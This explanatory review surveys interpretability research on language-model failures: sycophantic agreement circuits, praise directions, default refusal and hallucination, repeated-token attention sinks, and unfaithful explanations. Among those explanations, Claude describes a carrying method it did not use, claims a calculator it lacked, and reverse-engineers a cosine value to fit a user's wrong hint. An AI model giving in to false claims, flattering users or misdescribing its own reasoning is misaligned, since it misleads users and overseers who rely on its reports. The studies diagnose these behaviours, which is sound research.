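A researcher can look for the heads that carry the user's opinion by comparing a prompt that contains the opinion with one that doesn't. But the model's answer also changes between these prompts, so the comparison picks up every head that helps to output an answer. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a third prompt. The experiments used assistant-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with questions from science, medicine and engineering.

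In one of their examples the right answer is helium, option D, and the user claims that it is B, hydrogen. In the third prompt nobody gives an opinion, but the letters of these two options are swapped:

| | Plain prompt | Opinion prompt | Label-swapped prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter attached to helium | D | D | B |
| Letter the user names | none | B | none |
| Letter the model chooses | D | B | B |

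The model's answer changes from D to B in both altered prompts, but the change is a mistake only in the opinion prompt. Suppose a researcher copies one head's output from the plain run into each of the other two runs. If the head writes the chosen letter, the copied output should push the model back toward D in both runs. If the head carries the user's opinion, it should do so only in the opinion run, because the label-swapped run contains no opinion to remove.

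Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own, where it still chose the answer with the same content whenever the option letters or texts were swapped, and where it gave in to at least one wrong opinion from the user. In Llama, about a third of the questions that met the first two conditions also met the third. The results therefore describe how the model gives in, but do not explain why it resists on the other questions.

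The team first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and used the normalized logit difference to measure how far each patch restored the original preference. In the label-swapped run of Llama, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. The logit lens also showed all four options near 25 percent until layer 16. In the opinion run, patching began to restore the preference around layer 12. So some information about the user's opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

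Patching single heads revealed two groups. From layer 17 on, the heads that mattered in the opinion run also mattered in the label-swapped run (the two effects correlated at r = 0.85). Chen and colleagues call these answer-retrieval heads. Before layer 17, some heads, which they call opinion heads, had a strong effect in the opinion run but little effect in the label-swapped run (r = 0.26). Probes supported the distinction. They could recover the option the user had named from the output of the opinion heads, but little about the correct option. They could recover the option the model then chose from the output of the answer-retrieval heads.

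In Llama, a few opinion heads account for most of the effect. Copying the top four heads' outputs from the plain run into the opinion run reduced sycophantic answers from 100 percent of the selected questions to 13.5 percent. Setting a single head's output to zero raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6. The signal is more spread out in Mistral and Gemma, where patching ten heads in the same way left 18.6 percent and 23.0 percent of the sycophantic answers, respectively.

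An opinion head could carry the content of the user's answer, such as "hydrogen", or only a reference to the option the user named. To find out, the team copied head outputs between unrelated trivia questions. Copying an answer-retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer noticeably more likely in reply to the second. Copying an opinion head had about one fifth of this effect. The smaller effect is consistent with opinion heads mostly carrying a reference that later heads look up in the prompt, since the second prompt doesn't contain the first question's answer.

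In this setting, the user's opinion appears to redirect retrieval from the start, rather than making the model discard a right answer it has already retrieved. This fits the logit lens curves in *When Truth Is Overridden*, where the right answer never gained a strong lead. It is also compatible with the attention heads Pandey describes, because a model could register that the user's claim is false while a separate signal directs retrieval toward that claim.

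### Other ways of expressing an opinion

Chen and colleagues then changed how the user expressed the opinion and checked whether the same early heads in Llama had the largest effects. They tried three variations:

- The model answered trivia questions in its own words, with no option letters to copy.
- The user waited for the model's correct answer, rejected it and proposed another.
- The user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. Hydrogen, for instance, became "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

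In each case, 8 of the top 10 heads were the same as in the original test, and the effects across all early heads correlated strongly (r = 0.85, 0.73 and 0.86). The description test makes literal copying an unlikely explanation, and none of the top ten opinion heads met the team's criteria for an induction head.

The name "opinion head" may still be too narrow, since Chen and colleagues did not compare a user's opinion with a neutral mention of an option. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning option B moves models' answers part of the way toward it, and a head that refers back to an option could produce that effect too.

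When the user named no alternative and only wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only 4 of the top 10 heads matched, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Some heads contributed to giving in here but worked against it when the user proposed an answer. Probes could recover the model's original, correct answer from several of these heads after the user's challenge. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer and leave the model to choose another. The patching shows that the heads matter, but the evidence for suppression comes mainly from the probes. Mistral also used largely different heads for this kind of challenge. Gemma 2 gave in on only 12 usable questions, too few to analyze.

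This exception helps explain why the head studies are hard to combine. Genadi and colleagues studied challenges in which the user proposed no answer, and the heads they found attended to the user's doubt and the model's apology. They also found that the sycophancy direction overlapped little with a direction for truthfulness, whereas Pandey found heavily shared heads when users stated an answer. Pandey notes that the same heads can write in different directions for different tasks, so shared heads do not imply a shared direction. The two studies also used different kinds of pressure, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that different kinds can involve different heads.

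Who holds the opinion matters in some experiments but not in others. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, users had about the same influence whether they claimed to be experts or beginners, but an expert's opinion had more influence in the first person than in the third. Feng and colleagues compared "I think the answer might be" with "A Stanford professor suggests". When Qwen2.5 7B answered without reasoning, it abandoned 38 percent of its correct answers after the user's suggestion and 84 percent after the professor's. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned about 51 percent after either. The findings don't directly contradict each other, since the user in the second study was hesitant and claimed no expertise. Nobody has yet shown whether the opinion heads carry information about the speaker.

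### Praise and agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flattery and agreement have a common cause. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, a model can agree without praising the user, praise the user but still answer 6, or both agree and praise. The team built arithmetic and factual examples that independently varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise. They computed difference-in-means directions for praise, sycophantic agreement (with false claims) and genuine agreement (with true claims).

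In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout the network, with a cosine similarity below 0.2. The early layers thus seem to represent agreement in general, and the later layers seem to represent the two kinds separately.

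Adding each direction also mainly affected its own behavior. The direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of its effects on the other two behaviors averaged 1.0 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and the other behaviors by up to 7.9 points on average. The two kinds of agreement were also separable, though less clearly, on harder questions from TruthfulQA.

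The result for praise is convincing within these tests, but Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the praise into the examples themselves and had no natural test set for flattery. The distinction between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret. The two kinds differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so the directions may partly represent truth. The team leaves the relation to honesty open. In practice, a model that has learned not to endorse false claims may still flatter its users.

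Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction derived from examples of several behaviors overlaps with each behavior's own direction, so adding it can change all of them at once. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the behaviors share a mechanism.

### Preference training as a cause

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like to hear that they are right, so training on their preferences teaches models to agree. In support of this, Sharma and colleagues analyzed preference data and found that people tended to favor replies that matched their beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined the idea in three datasets and found a weaker pattern. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where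 agreement was appropriate. Training on such data can reward unwarranted agreement in some areas without teaching models to flatter in general.

Training that doesn't use human preferences between replies can also increase sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Flan-PaLM-8B, which Google trained on tasks phrased as instructions, repeated the user's opinion 26 percent more often than its base model, PaLM-8B.

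Base models, which lack assistant training, provide a more direct test. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave base and instruction-trained models from four families multiple-choice questions, along with arguments, attributed to other AI models, for a wrong answer. They used only questions that both versions answered correctly with high confidence. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model switched to the wrong answer at least as often as the trained one. In one condition, training reduced the rate for Qwen2.5 from 92.0 to 37.9 percent.

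This means preference training can't be the only origin of the behavior, at least under this kind of pressure. B is a likely continuation of a text that says three sources agree on B, so the result doesn't show that base models have a goal of pleasing anyone. The trained Llama 3.1 8B was also sensitive to consensus. It gave in on 76 percent of questions when three other models agreed on a wrong answer, but on only 5 percent when one of the three argued for the right one.

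The effect in Llama occurs in roughly the same place that Chen and colleagues found. Patching the residual stream at layer 12 or earlier did not restore the right answer. Patching at layer 14 recovered 38 percent of the right answer's lost probability, and patching at layer 18 or later recovered about 97 percent. Within this range, attention produced the effect, and the MLPs had no measurable role.

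Chen and colleagues compared the heads before and after assistant training, using the bare statement "The answer is (B)" because a base model has no fixed convention about who "I" refers to. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The trained version's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 in that version and 0.051 in the base model. The answer-retrieval heads hardly changed, with average effects of 0.118 and 0.117. Training seems to have amplified an existing route from a stated answer to the model's choice. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) similarly proposes that later training tunes a cue-following mechanism learned in pretraining.

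Preference training can also reduce sycophancy. Pandey trained two models on pairs of replies in which the preferred one resisted the user's error. Sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 percent in Mistral 7B and from 52 to 28 percent in Gemma 2 2B, although a probe for the shared signal worked about as well as before. Sycophancy was also lower in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (3.5 percent) than in Llama 3.1 70B (39 percent), which has the same base model but had different later training. But it was 3.6 times as high in Zephyr 7B, a preference-trained model, as in the Mistral model it came from.

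The common explanation is therefore partly right. Preference training can strengthen sycophancy, as the title of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also indicates, or weaken it, depending on which replies it rewards. Base models already tend to follow an answer stated in the prompt. These comparisons mostly concern factual answers, so they don't show how much preference training contributes to flattery.

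### Reasoning before answering

All the head-level results for stated opinions come from models that answer immediately. Feng and colleagues asked six models, all from early 2025 or before, to answer with and without writing out their reasoning first. On questions the models had originally answered correctly, reasoning usually made them less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. The rate fell from 51 to 25 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 38 to 8 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 5 to 1 percent in OpenAI's o3-mini, but rose from 8 to 17 percent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were more sycophantic on questions of opinion, with or without reasoning.

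The team used the tuned lens to track the preference for the user's answer at ten points during the reasoning of three open models. Some responses began with a lean toward the user's answer and moved away from it, while others began with the unbiased answer and moved toward the user's. The team had grouped the responses by their final answers, so the end points were expected, but the starting points show that the model's initial preference did not always determine its answer. Asking for reasoning also shifted the preference away from the user's answer before the model had written anything.

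The written reasoning was a poor guide to these shifts. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the text usually didn't mention the user's suggestion or examine it with extra care. When the final answer was sycophantic, the reasoning on factual questions most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the user's. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that supported the user's answer.

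## Hallucination and unfaithful explanations

A model hallucinates when it states false information as if it were true, such as when it invents a fact to support a user's wrong answer. Models also hallucinate without any pressure from the user, usually about things they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for current models, which measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly.

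Models also misdescribe their own reasoning. A model may give the right sum and then describe a method it didn't use, or report a calculation it never carried out. Asking the model how it reached its answer is little help, because that reply may be inaccurate too. Patching can help only once a researcher has some idea of what to compare. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that starts from a single prompt and produces candidate explanations.

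### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a substitute for a model's MLPs that is easier to interpret than the original neurons. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few of its features at a time, but it predicts what the MLPs will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding the vector it receives. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

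ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

Here aⱼ lists the activations of the features that read from layer j, the matrix Dⱼₖ converts them into a contribution to layer k, and ŷₖ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer k. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. About 235 of them are active on an average token.

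The transcoder is not accurate enough to stand in for the MLPs by itself. In an 18-layer research model, replacing all the MLPs with the best transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore build a separate version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed corrections and copy the attention weights from the original run. On that prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. The direct effect of one feature on another also becomes simple to compute:

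effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum of all the direct routes between the two features, including those through attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error corrections and the candidate next tokens.

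Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph by deleting whatever has little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and cuts the amount of behavior explained by 20 percent. They then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate each one, and group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested the hypotheses by intervening in Claude itself. For *the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, the graph showed a route from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "say Austin", and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features in Claude weakened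 the Texas features and led Claude to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, led Claude to answer *Sacramento*.

### Limits of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

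A major gap is that the graphs don't explain why an attention head attended where it did. The method copies the attention weights from the original run, so a graph can show only what information the head moved. On a text that mentions *Aunt Sally* and ends with a second *Aunt*, the graph traces the prediction *Sally* back to the earlier *Sally* but leaves out the interesting part, the matching step that induction heads perform. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

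The error corrections are also a problem because they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error corrections, so the team couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature may matter because something has switched it off. Many features are narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Claude completed twelve prompts with the word *during*, but no feature was active on all twelve.

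The replacement model may also reach the right output by different steps from the original model. When the team made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. The interventions are also fairly coarse tests. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try several layers and report the layer with the largest effect.

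In a joint review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that other groups reproduced many of the findings in small open models. For example, Gemma 2 2B also goes through a "Texas" step on a version of the Dallas prompt. They also say that each graph covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds two numbers in general.

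The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 was a useful comparison because Hanna and colleagues had already traced it by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a graph for the sentence about the war, with 1711 as the start year. The researchers found features that favor later years, but some of these favored large numbers almost regardless of the start year, and one was active only for start years from 1706 to 1714. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues described had responded to start years across the whole range. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the narrow features probably come from the transcoder's training, which favors features that are rarely active.

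### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin. When it continues *Michael Batkin plays the sport of* as ordinary text, it writes *Pickleball*, a reasonable guess since the name of a sport nearly always follows such words. But when a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit that prevents the guess.

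In the graph for the apology, "can't answer" features promote declining. They receive input from features that are active in almost any user-assistant chat, so they seem to be on by default. "Unknown name" features increase their activity. For the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Finding this suppression required comparing the two prompts, because the suppressed features would not appear in an ordinary graph for the Jordan prompt.

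In a simplified example with invented numbers, the chat format adds 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and a familiar name subtracts 4. The total for Batkin is 5, so Claude declines. The total for Jordan is −1, so the feature stays off and Claude answers.

Most of the interventions fit this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Claude name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as *Hypothetical* or *Underspecified* instead of *Basketball*. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, so the team concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

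The account suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, while none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. When the team strongly suppressed these features on the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually declined. Apparently the familiar name had switched off the default refusal even though Claude couldn't recall a paper, and Claude then made a plausible guess.

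This is one hallucination about one person, so it does not show how many other hallucinations have the same cause. It does suggest that the circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the particular fact.

### Features for known and unknown names

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Gemma 2 with a larger set of names. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. If a model got at least two facts about something right, they counted it as known, and if it got every fact wrong, they counted it as unknown. They discarded the rest. Then they scored each sparse autoencoder feature on the last token of the name:

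separation score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

For unknown names they subtracted in the opposite order. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories and chose the highest, which excluded features specific to, say, basketball players. The best features were in the middle layers. The best one for unknown names responded to *Michael Joordan* and to an invented Beatles song, *Turquoise Submarine*.

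The team had found these features in the base model, but steering with them also changed the chat model's behavior. On 100 questions about unknown names, the unmodified Gemma 2 2B declined to answer some of the time. Adding the "unknown" feature made it decline almost always, while adding the "known" feature lowered the rate slightly. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced how often it declined. The results suggest that assistant training connected declining to an existing familiarity signal. However, the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

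Ferrando and colleagues also found an effect on attention, which the Claude graphs could not have shown. Certain heads in later layers carry facts about a name to the last token, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less, even to known names, and adding the "known" feature made them attend more. So the familiarity signal seems to affect whether the model retrieves a fact as well as whether it declines to answer.

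Even when the model went on to answer, its internal activity contained some information about likely errors. An earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had a feature that responds to text about unknown or undisclosed information. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, this feature was more active before the wrong answer about 73 percent of the time.

### Small models that answer by default

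Not every chat model declines to answer by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the training data ended. Without the obscure questions, the test could not separate what a model doesn't know from what is simply recent.

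Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. The declined questions were all about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question about such events named a year. On the obscure older questions, it was wrong about two thirds of the time and never declined. It seems to have declined because of the year in the question rather than its own lack of knowledge.

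A probe on Qwen's last layer, applied before Qwen had written anything, predicted whether it would decline or give a wrong answer. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from the question's text and category. In the logit lens, the probe's direction mostly favored versions of the word *as*, which begins Qwen's usual phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei added this direction once, just before the first word of the reply, for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. At a strength slightly below the length of the residual stream vector, 97 percent of the replies began like a refusal, up from 10 percent. But only 30 percent declined, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing Qwen to start with the usual opening words, without changing its activations, had about the same result. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins but doesn't reliably make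 Qwen decline.

Subtracting the direction turned 77 percent of refusals into wrong answers, so Qwen had not been withholding facts it could have given. Most of its correct answers stayed correct after the same change. Kazei also searched 32,768 sparse autoencoder features and found one that promotes the opening *As*, but none specific to invented answers. Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default and invents one when the fact is missing, which is the reverse of the account for Claude.

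The missing feature is only weak evidence, because the sparse autoencoder captured about half of the variation in these activations. The pattern of refusals is more convincing. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5 percent of the recent questions it didn't get right, so Kazei groups it with Claude. Meta had trained Llama 3 models to decline questions they tended to get wrong, which may explain the difference. Kazei also places Gemma 2 in this group, but the results of Ferrando and colleagues fit two explanations about equally well. Either the model declines by default and recognition switches this off, or an "unknown" signal switches declining on.

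### A role-played "I don't know"

A model can also deny knowing an answer that it can give in another context. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Claude replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks instead. When given no role, or told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

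The attribution graph for this reply led from "preschool student" to features for preschool-age children, and then to features for role-playing as a child. These increased the activity of an "I don't know" feature. Tripling the strength of one of the child features made Claude answer "I'm 5 years old!" when asked its age.

A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also contributed. It was active for the graduate student too, so it wasn't enough to make Claude decline. It was not active for the square root of 25, which the preschool character did answer, and activating it there made the character more likely to decline. The circuit depends on both the role and the difficulty of the question. Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result from one graph, but it shows how identical replies of "I don't know" could have different causes.

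### A false account of addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the answer showed a different method.

Claude used several routes at once. One estimated the rough size of the sum and activated a feature for sums near 92. Another used the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95. The graph contained no step for carrying a 1. The team also made a graph for the chat in which they had asked for the explanation, and found the same features behind the answer.

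Interventions by Ameisen and colleagues supported the view that the routes are separate. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place, and the rough size of the answer stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave a result that fit less well, because Claude answered 91 where the same logic predicts 92.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed Claude's prediction from 1995 to 1998, so the feature is probably not just a memorized response to one kind of prompt.

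The details may still depend on the method used to find them. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues cites evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Transcoders may split such a helix into many separate features that look like entries in a table. Neither description resembles carrying a 1, so Claude's explanation would be wrong either way.

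The mismatch likely arises because Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by getting better at predicting answers. Nothing in this training requires the explanation to match the computation. Claude also gave the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer.

### Working backwards from a hint

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can contribute to that answer, because the model's earlier words are part of its input. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases of written reasoning. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did so by computing the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.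 The graphs are incomplete, so the team could not rule out some hidden computation, such as a preference for values that cosines often take.

In the third case, Claude again needed the cosine of 23,423, which it would then multiply by 5. This time the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, which was wrong. Claude gave 0.8 as the cosine, although the true value is about 0.755 in radians. The graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the hint by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8.

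The team then varied the hint. On the cosine problem, Claude consistently reached whatever answer the user suggested. On the square root problem, it always gave 8 as the root of 64 and reached the right answer, sometimes after second-guessing itself. This behavioral test alone shows that the hint influenced the cosine answer but not the square root answer. The graph also shows that Claude chose the intermediate number to fit the hint, rather than making a random error that happened to match it.

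The graph does not show why Claude used the hint. That probably depends on attention, which the method does not explain, and the researchers could only speculate that features related to sycophancy were involved. They had also chosen these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, so the example doesn't show that the method would detect false reasoning that nobody suspected.

The same study does contain a case in which the graphs contradicted the researchers' expectations. Claude completed a couplet that began *He saw a carrot and had to grab it* with the line *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, and the "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of *like* in the middle of the line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only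 when it reached the last word.

When the team suppressed the *rabbit* features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in *habit*. They also replaced the planned words with *green* at different positions, but the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. When they inserted features for *rabbit* or *green* in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Claude may not always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

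## Three odd failures: repeated words, decimal comparison and the seahorse emoji

Researchers have also looked for the causes of some odd failures. When users told ChatGPT and other models to repeat a single word, the models wrote it many times and then drifted into unrelated text. Several models ranked 9.11 above 9.8. Some chatbots wrote that there is a seahorse emoji and then printed one wrong emoji after another. The evidence for the proposed mechanisms varies a lot. Researchers could stop the drift from repeated words by changing one neuron's activity, but the explanation for the seahorse error comes mostly from reading intermediate layers.

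### Repeated words and attention sinks

Nasr and colleagues described the problem with repeated words in 2023. It attracted attention because some of the unrelated text was memorized training data, which ChatGPT doesn't normally reproduce. They also noticed that the vector for the repeated word came to resemble the vector for the marker that many models place at the start of a text, but they had only an intuitive explanation for this. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the resemblance to how models process the first token of any text.

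A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token contains anything useful. Heads in many models then put much of their weight on the first token and copy almost no information from it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Xiao and colleagues had earlier found that models need attention sinks to write fluently.

The network therefore needs some way to distinguish the first token from the rest. In Llama 2 7B, this begins in the first attention layer, where each head mostly attends to tokens other than the current one. A head can only attend to the current position and earlier ones, so at the first position it has to put all its weight on the first token. Its output there contains only that token's information, which doesn't happen later in ordinary text. A single neuron in the MLP that follows can use this difference to separate first tokens from all others.

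In the next layer, two neurons respond to the mark by adding very large values to the vector at the first position. Yona and colleagues call them sink neurons. Heads in later layers then attend strongly to this unusually long vector.

### Why a long repetition looks like a first token

The mark depends on whether the attention heads have mixed in information from different tokens, not on the token's position itself. In a long repetition, the heads have hardly any different tokens to attend to.

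Suppose a prompt contains ten words of instructions and then *dog* many times. Llama 2 uses position to compute the attention weights, but not to compute the vectors that a head averages with those weights. In the first layer, every copy of *dog* therefore gives a head the same vector v. How the head divides its weight among the copies makes no difference, since 0.3v + 0.7v = v. Only the ten instruction words can make the head's output differ from its output for a single *dog* at the start of a text.

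The instruction words have less influence as the repetitions add up. Suppose there are ten instruction words and each attracts 20 times as much attention as each *dog*, so that together they count for as much as 200 copies. After 50 repetitions, the copies receive 50/250, or 20 percent, of the weight. After 1,000 they receive 83 percent, and after 4,000 they receive 95 percent.

Yona and colleagues proved a general version of this. After one attention layer, the distance between the vector at the last of n copies and the vector for a single copy is at most

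2rk·e^δ / n

Here k is the number of tokens before the repetition, r is the length of the longest token vector, and δ is a constant that restricts how unequal the attention weights can be. Doubling the repetitions halves this limit. The team extended the proof to any number of layers, so with enough repetitions the final vectors become indistinguishable too. The proof is about very long sequences and may not apply to the lengths a real model can process, so they also measured the effect in Llama 2. They repeated *cat*, *dog*, *the* and a nonsense word 500 times each after a short opening. The output of the first attention layer moved close to its output for the same token alone.

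The model therefore marks late copies of the word as first tokens, and the sink neurons enlarge the vectors of these copies. Heads in later layers then attend to the copies as strongly as they normally attend to the start of a text.

### Testing the sink neurons

To find the sink neurons, the team ranked MLP neurons by how much they added to the vector at the start-of-text marker. They then set the top candidates to zero on a prompt with 1,200 repetitions. In Llama 2, zeroing the sink neurons greatly shortened the vectors at both the start-of-text marker and the repeated words, which is good evidence that the same neurons act in both places.

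The original LLaMA 7B has one sink neuron, while Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B each have two. Producing a sink took 450 repetitions in LLaMA, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3. The account of how the first attention layer marks a token applies only to Llama 2, because that layer behaved differently in the other models.

Permanently removing the sink neurons would also remove the attention sink at the real first token, which the model needs. The team's repair instead records a sink neuron's value at the second token of the prompt, where the neuron is normally inactive, and assigns that value to every later token, including those the model writes. The first token keeps its large vector, but no other token can acquire one in this way.

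In the published examples, the repaired model continued to repeat the word where the original had drifted into other text. These examples connect the sink neurons to the behavior as well as to the length of the vectors, but Yona and colleagues did not report how often the repair works. They tested whether it harms other abilities by running three models on five standard benchmarks. The 15 scores changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. They call these changes negligible, which seems fair for the two Llama models. Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the repair may slightly harm that model. They did not run the benchmarks on Llama 3.

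The mechanism also led to a new prediction. In Llama 2, different first-layer heads mark different groups of tokens. If a sequence contains only tokens from one group, that group's head has nothing outside the group to attend to, so it should mark these tokens even though they are not identical. The team found that such tokens did get unusually long vectors. This is hard to explain if repetition itself causes the problem, and it means a filter for repeated words would miss some cases. However, the team did not measure how often these sequences make a model drift.

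### What the account leaves unexplained

Some words, including *Another*, *bit* and *dust*, did not produce sinks in Llama 2 when the team repeated them. Because the proof applies to every word, these may need more repetitions than the team used. Their vectors may also fail to activate the sink neurons for some other reason. Yona and colleagues suggest only that other factors are involved.

The mechanism also doesn't explain why the model then writes text from its training data. Perhaps a model that processes each repeated word as the start of a new text stops following the instructions and begins an unrelated document. That could explain the change of subject, but not why the new text is memorized rather than original.

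The paper's example of a leak is weak. After 50 repetitions of *as*, Pythia-12B wrote a short explanation of 3D printing. The team matched this to a page in Pythia's training data, but the wording differs, and many websites explain 3D printing in similar terms. Pythia is also not one of the models in which the team identified sink neurons, and those models all needed far more than 50 repetitions, so the example could have a different cause.

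### Bible verses, dates and 9.11

The failure that sink neurons explain depends on the length of the prompt, while the decimal error depends on the numbers and wording of the question. A model may claim that 9.11 exceeds 9.8 because it compares 11 with 8. Levy and Geva reported in 2025 that language models represent numbers digit by digit rather than as single values, which would make such a mistake easier. But this alone doesn't explain why the same model answers correctly when the question is worded one way and incorrectly when it is worded another way.

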